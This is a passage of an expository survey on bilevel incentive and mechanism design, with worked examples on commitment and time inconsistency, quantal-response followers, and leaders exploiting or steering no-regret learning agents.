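The algorithm climbs the smoothed objective from several random starting points while reducing τ. It then scores each result against the follower's true, unsmoothed reply and keeps the best one. Sinha tested it on security games with 40 to 400 targets, using ten starting points. On small and medium games it finished much sooner than the commercial solver Gurobi, with similar payoffs for the leader. On the largest games both methods reached the one-hour limit, and neither was consistently better.

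Sinha also applied the method to wildlife patrols, using 1,592 location records from elephants in Lobéké National Park. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more sites, and the best patrols concentrated on the sites that elephants visited most.

The method's result is provably nearly optimal if at least one starting point leads to the global maximum of the smoothed objective. Sinha also proves that finding a nearly optimal commitment is NP-hard, even when the follower's reply is always unique. We therefore can't expect any fast method to find such a starting point in every game.

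### What the guarantees require

| Source | Condition on the agents | Guarantee for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One strongly stable equilibrium | Global optimum if the objective is strongly convex, otherwise a local one |
| Li and colleagues | Strongly monotone game | Bounds that tighten quickly if the objective is strongly convex |
| Maljkovic and colleagues | One equilibrium | Local optimum |
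| Vasileiou and colleagues | Strongly monotone game, with a separate charge for each agent | Social optimum, if the social cost is strongly convex |
| Sinha | One best reply | Near-optimum if some starting point reaches the global maximum |
| *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* | None, because entropy selects the equilibrium | None |

Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues apply the convexity condition to the designer's objective after substituting equilibrium play into it. This is hard to check if the designer can't write down the equilibrium. The condition holds for two identical firms, because revenue is 8θ − 2θ²/3 while they produce, and the negative of this, which the designer minimises, is strongly convex. It fails when firm 2 has costs of 3.2, because revenue then has two peaks, so a gradient method can stop at the lower one.

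Liu and colleagues also consider games with several equilibria. If each equilibrium is isolated and stable, their algorithm settles at the one the agents' learning leads to. If the equilibria form a continuous region, the matrix has no inverse. They suggest assuming that agents choose with some randomness, which makes the equilibrium unique and may also be more realistic.

Local learning can also converge to play that isn't an equilibrium. In Mirrlees's example, an agent who adjusts in small steps from the right-hand peak stays there as the designer raises x past 1. The gradient formula correctly describes this agent's movements, but it leads the designer to the same false solution as the first-order conditions. At that solution, an agent who compares every option would choose the other peak. The strong monotonicity condition excludes such cases.

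When agents choose among a few separate actions, the gradient can be accurate and still point away from the best design. Suppose the firm with two workers offers each a bonus of 1.50. Both shirk, and slightly larger bonuses wouldn't change that. A small increase in both bonuses therefore gains the firm nothing and costs it an average of 0.4 per unit of increase, because the project still succeeds a fifth of the time. A firm that follows the gradient cuts the bonuses to zero, although bonuses of 2 could earn it more than three times as much. It would find this out only by trying larger bonuses, so it helps to search broadly over designs before using a gradient method to refine the best candidates.

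## What if the designer cannot commit, or the agents do not play the equilibrium?

Search and gradient methods both predict how agents will respond to rules that stay in force. The prediction fails if the agents expect the designer to change the rules, or if their response isn't an equilibrium.

### Promises the designer will want to break

Suppose a government plans to tax the income from new factories, which many small investors must build before the tax is due. Building k factories costs the investors k²/200 in total and earns them k, of which the government takes a share θ. They keep (1 − θ)k − k²/200, which is largest at k = 100(1 − θ). The government is benevolent and maximises what the investors keep plus 1.5 times the revenue, because each unit of revenue lets it cut another tax that does more harm.

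If the government can bind itself, its best tax is 25 per cent. But once the factories are built, a higher tax can't reduce their number. It only moves money from the investors, where a unit counts as 1, to the treasury, where it counts as 1.5, so the best tax is then 100 per cent.

| Case | Tax | Factories | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | 25% | 75 | 56.25 |
| Investors believe the promise and the government breaks it | 100% | 75 | 84.38 |
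| Investors foresee the change | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| A law bans the tax | 0% | 100 | 50 |

Investors who can work this out don't believe a promise of a 25 per cent tax, so they build nothing. A crude ban on the tax would be far better than letting the government choose.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem is general. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done, and if later policies are chosen the same way. The policy that is best in advance usually isn't consistent, which economists call time inconsistency. In the example, raising the tax from 25 per cent changes welfare directly by +37.5 per unit of θ and through investment by −37.5, but only the direct effect remains after the investors have built.

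The example simplifies one in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), where a government that needs a fixed revenue also ends up taxing capital at 100 per cent and people save nothing. Kydland and Prescott's own examples include a flood plain where nobody should build, but people do because they know the government will protect the houses once they exist.

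The commitment problem can arise even when the designer and the agents have the same aims. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, gives two conditions that together create it: expected policy has to influence private decisions, and those decisions have to affect other people. Here each investor ignores the benefit that everyone gets from the revenue on one more factory.

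Without commitment, the designer's program loses its outer maximisation. The task is now to find a pair (θ, s) that satisfies two conditions:

s ∈ E(θ), and W(θ, s) ≥ W(θ′, s) for every θ′ ∈ Θ.

A designer who cannot commit is one more player, so the two-level problem becomes a single equilibrium problem, as if the designer and the agents chose simultaneously. This assumes that each agent is too small to influence the designer's later choice. A single large investor would become the leader, choosing its investment in anticipation of the designer's response.

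Many designers can commit to this year's rules but not to next year's. The seller whose buyer values an item at 1 or 3 does best to charge 3 and never cut the price. But if the buyer refuses, the seller thinks a value of 1 more likely and may want to cut the price to 1. A buyer with a value of 3 who expects this has a reason to wait. If the two will trade again, that buyer also has a reason to hide the value, since reporting it tells the seller what to charge next time.

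The ordinary revelation principle therefore fails. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, prove a replacement in which a mechanism specifies what the designer learns as well as who gets what. *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (2019) connects such problems to games that a decision-maker plays against their own later selves. The problem still has two levels within each period, but the designer's later selves are extra players in it.

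### Making a promise credible

Repetition can replace a binding promise. Suppose factories last one year, the government sets the tax every year, and, once deceived, investors expect a 100 per cent tax from then on. Breaking the promise raises welfare by about 28 this year and lowers it by 56.25 in each later year. The government keeps its word if it values next year's welfare at least a third as much as this year's.

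This works only if the public can see what the government did. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes an exchange rate, which everyone can observe, with one that targets money growth, which people have to infer from inflation. Under a money growth target, an unlucky shock can look like a broken promise, so even a bank that kept its word will sometimes lose the public's trust for a while. Permanent distrust is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years* notes that the literature contains remarkably little on how central bankers establish a reputation.

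A law that is slow to change is another remedy, but such laws have to be simple. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a fixed rule for inflation or the exchange rate may be worse than full discretion if it stops the government from reacting to large shocks. But Stokey points out that a simple rule also restrains short-sighted or incompetent governments.

The government can also hand the decision to someone with different aims. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent minus any inflation that people did not expect, and the policymaker wants unemployment of 3 per cent and no inflation. The policymaker's loss is half the squared gap between unemployment and its target, plus γ/2 times squared inflation. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker creates some to reduce unemployment. People foresee this, and in equilibrium inflation is 2/γ per cent while unemployment stays at 5 per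 cent. With γ = 1, inflation is 2 per cent. A central banker with γ = 4 would reduce it to 0.5 per cent without raising average unemployment, but would also do less to steady unemployment after a shock. Kenneth Rogoff proposed such "conservative" central bankers in 1985.

Choosing the banker is itself a two-level problem. The government now chooses γ, and the inner problem is the game between the banker and the public. Delegation therefore restores the original structure by moving the commitment to an earlier date, but it fails if the government can later overrule the banker.

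### Agents who make mistakes

The other assumption is that agents play an equilibrium in E(θ). A common alternative is quantal response, which *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) traces to Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995). An agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response.

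In the earlier game, the leader commits to Up with probability p. The follower gets p from Left and 1 − p from Right, and the leader gets 2 more if the follower plays Right rather than Left. Against a perfect follower, the leader does best at p = 0.5, or 0.49 to avoid relying on a tie.

| λ | Leader's best p | Leader's payoff | Payoff from staying at p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.54 | 2.50 |
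| 2 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 3.47 | 3.25 |
| No mistakes | 0.5 | 3.50 | 3.49 |

At p = 0.49, Right is better for the follower by only 0.02, so an error-prone follower plays Left almost half the time. For λ from 2 to 100, the leader does better by giving up some payoff to make Right clearly better for the follower. At λ = 1, the follower reacts so weakly that the leader may as well play Up.

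The problem still has two levels, but a formula replaces E(θ). With one follower, the formula gives exactly one reply, so an optimist and a pessimist make the same prediction. *Responding to Promises* (2024) describes the quantal reply as a best response to payoffs that include a bonus for entropy, the same device that Sinha's gradient method uses for smoothing. With several agents, each agent's errors depend on the others', so the designer must again find an equilibrium, and there may be more than one.

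*Beyond Best Response* (2026) proves that the leader's best payoff approaches the commitment value as λ grows, provided the leader can get arbitrarily close to that value using commitments to which the follower has a unique best response. The best commitment need not approach the usual one.

### Agents who learn

Agents who play repeatedly may adjust to past results instead of working out an equilibrium. An agent's regret after T rounds is the payoff the best single action would have earned over those rounds, minus what the agent earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. Multiplicative weights, a popular no-regret method, gives an action more probability the more it would have earned so far.

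If the rules stay fixed and every agent is a no-regret learner, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The designer can then keep the original program and replace E(θ) with this larger set. But a designer who can change the rules while the agents learn has more options.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a leader playing repeatedly against one no-regret learner. Let V be the leader's commitment value, the most it could earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy to a follower that always best-responds. They proved that for any ε > 0, the leader can earn at least (V − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds, where o(T) grows more slowly than T. The leader must know the learner's payoffs, and the learner must have no weakly dominated action, which is one that some mixture of its other actions always does at least as well as.

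The leader only has to move slightly away from the tie. Suppose it plays Up with probability 0.45 for a million rounds, and the follower's regret is at most 1,000. Left earns the follower 0.1 less per round than Right on average, so the follower can play Left in at most 10,000 rounds. The leader then averages at least 3.43 per round, compared with a commitment value of 3.5.

In this game the leader can't beat 3.5 by more than a vanishing amount, because the learner has only two actions. With three actions, it sometimes can. Here is Deng and colleagues' example, with one small payoff set to 0.1 and the leader's payoff first:

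| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The commitment value is 0. If the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, a perfect follower picks Middle, and otherwise no column gives the leader more than 0. Suppose the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

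| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

For about 450 rounds the learner plays Right against Bottom, and the leader collects 2 each time. The leader's average over the whole game is 0.9 per round, which approaches 1 as the game gets longer and the small payoff shrinks. The same plan works against any mean-based learner, meaning one, such as multiplicative weights, that rarely plays an action whose past total payoff is far behind another's. Deng and colleagues mention a related result by Mark Braverman and colleagues (2018), in which a seller facing a mean-based buyer earns more than the best one-shot auction would.

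The learner in the example earns 0, which is the most that any single action would have earned. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) therefore describes such learners as predictable but not necessarily exploitable. But Middle would have earned 1 in every round in which the learner played Right. A no-swap-regret learner checks, for each action it used, whether another action would have earned more over those same rounds. Deng and colleagues proved that the leader can't earn more than VT + o(T) against such a learner. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the leader's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that games with private information require a stronger condition.

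Adding learners can hurt the leader. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns less than its commitment value. The leader can still guarantee a value that the paper defines by letting the followers play a correlated equilibrium.

A mean-based learner's reply depends on the whole history of play, so the leader has to choose a sequence of actions instead of a single θ, and the original two-level problem no longer applies. Deng and colleagues write the leader's choice as a control problem whose state is the total payoff each of the learner's actions would have earned so far.

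Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that planning such a path is hard. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method will in some cases fall short of the best sequence of actions by more than a fixed amount per round. This holds for every fixed deterministic learner that meets a quantitative version of the mean-based condition, even though the leader knows exactly how the learner updates. Randomising makes the one-shot commitment problem easy, but it doesn't help here. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the leader can play a best response to the learner's current strategy in each round, and its total falls short of the optimum by at most the learner's regret.

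### Paying learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

A designer who can pay the agents may be able to choose which equilibrium they learn. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who knows the game and a bound on the players' regret, sees what they do, and can pay them but not fine them.

The service contract with a cancellation clause has a good equilibrium, (High, buy), and a poor one, (Low, don't buy). Suppose an agency that can observe quality pays the provider a small amount α for High quality, plus 1 if the customer doesn't buy. It also pays the customer α for buying, plus 1 if the quality is Low. Whatever the other does, the provider is now better off by at least α choosing High rather than Low, and the customer is better off by at least α buying rather than not.

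If α = 0.05 and each side's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, then each side departs from the target in at most 20,000 rounds, or 2 per cent. The larger payments are due only when the other side departs, so the agency pays each side at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 per round on average. A larger α speeds up learning but costs more. If regret grows like √T, the best choice of α makes the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink like T^(−1/4), so making both ten times smaller can take 10,000 times as many rounds.

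The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed budget is enough in every game, because players can remain in a poor equilibrium until the money runs out. In games with several moves, where the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make, a fixed limit on each round's payment isn't enough either. Steering works if that limit can grow with T, but the guaranteed rate falls to T^(−1/8). To reach an equilibrium in which players randomise, the mediator also has to send recommendations.

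Steering better justifies the optimistic designer's program, because the designer can solve for the best equilibrium and then pay agents to learn it, at an average cost that tends to zero.

### A designer who doesn't know the agents' payoffs

If the designer doesn't know what the agents want, it can't compute E(θ) for any θ. It has to infer their payoffs from their responses, which can be difficult when the agents are learners. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner keeps it below its commitment value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games.

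The leader can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates, such as the formula and step sizes of certain gradient methods. It first uses a vanishing share of the rounds to estimate the learner's payoffs. It then commits to a strategy slightly inside the region where the desired reply is best according to those estimates. The leader still solves a two-level problem, but with estimated payoffs.

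The time needed depends heavily on the learner. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a polynomial number of rounds is enough against no-swap-regret learners, while some mean-based learners require exponentially many. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) explains that mean-based learners are slow to forget, so each new question has to outweigh all the earlier play. Its method avoids needing exponentially many rounds by searching only for a locally optimal commitment.

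A follower's mistakes can help the designer learn its payoffs. A quantal follower's choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas a perfect follower's choices show only which action is best. The logarithm of the odds between two actions is λ times the difference in their payoffs, so if λ = 10 and the follower picks Right 73 per cent of the time, Right is better by about 0.1. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) uses this relationship to recover a follower's payoffs.

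Payments remove the impossibility. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the designer adjusts its payments to keep an agent's total reward low, while the agent learns to raise it. At the equilibrium of this contest, the payments cancel the agent's preferences. If action A is worth 0.3 more to the agent than action B, the payment for B is 0.3 higher, so the designer can read the gap from the average payments. With several agents, the designer uses signals and payments to hold the others' actions fixed while it studies one.

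This works against any no-regret learners and takes M^O(1)/ε² rounds to reach precision ε, where M is the number of joint actions. The designer can then steer the agents to within poly(M)/T^(1/4) of the best value it could achieve, after payments, in a correlated equilibrium. But M grows exponentially with the number of agents.

A designer who can't learn the payoffs exactly can leave a margin for error. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) studies a leader who plans for its worst outcome among all replies that give the follower within δ of its best payoff. This is the pessimistic problem with a larger set in place of E(θ). With δ = 0.1, the plan also protects against payoff estimates that are each off by up to 0.05. In the game with Up and Down, the leader should then choose p just under 0.45. This guarantees the leader almost 3.45, whereas p = 0.49 could yield only 1.49.
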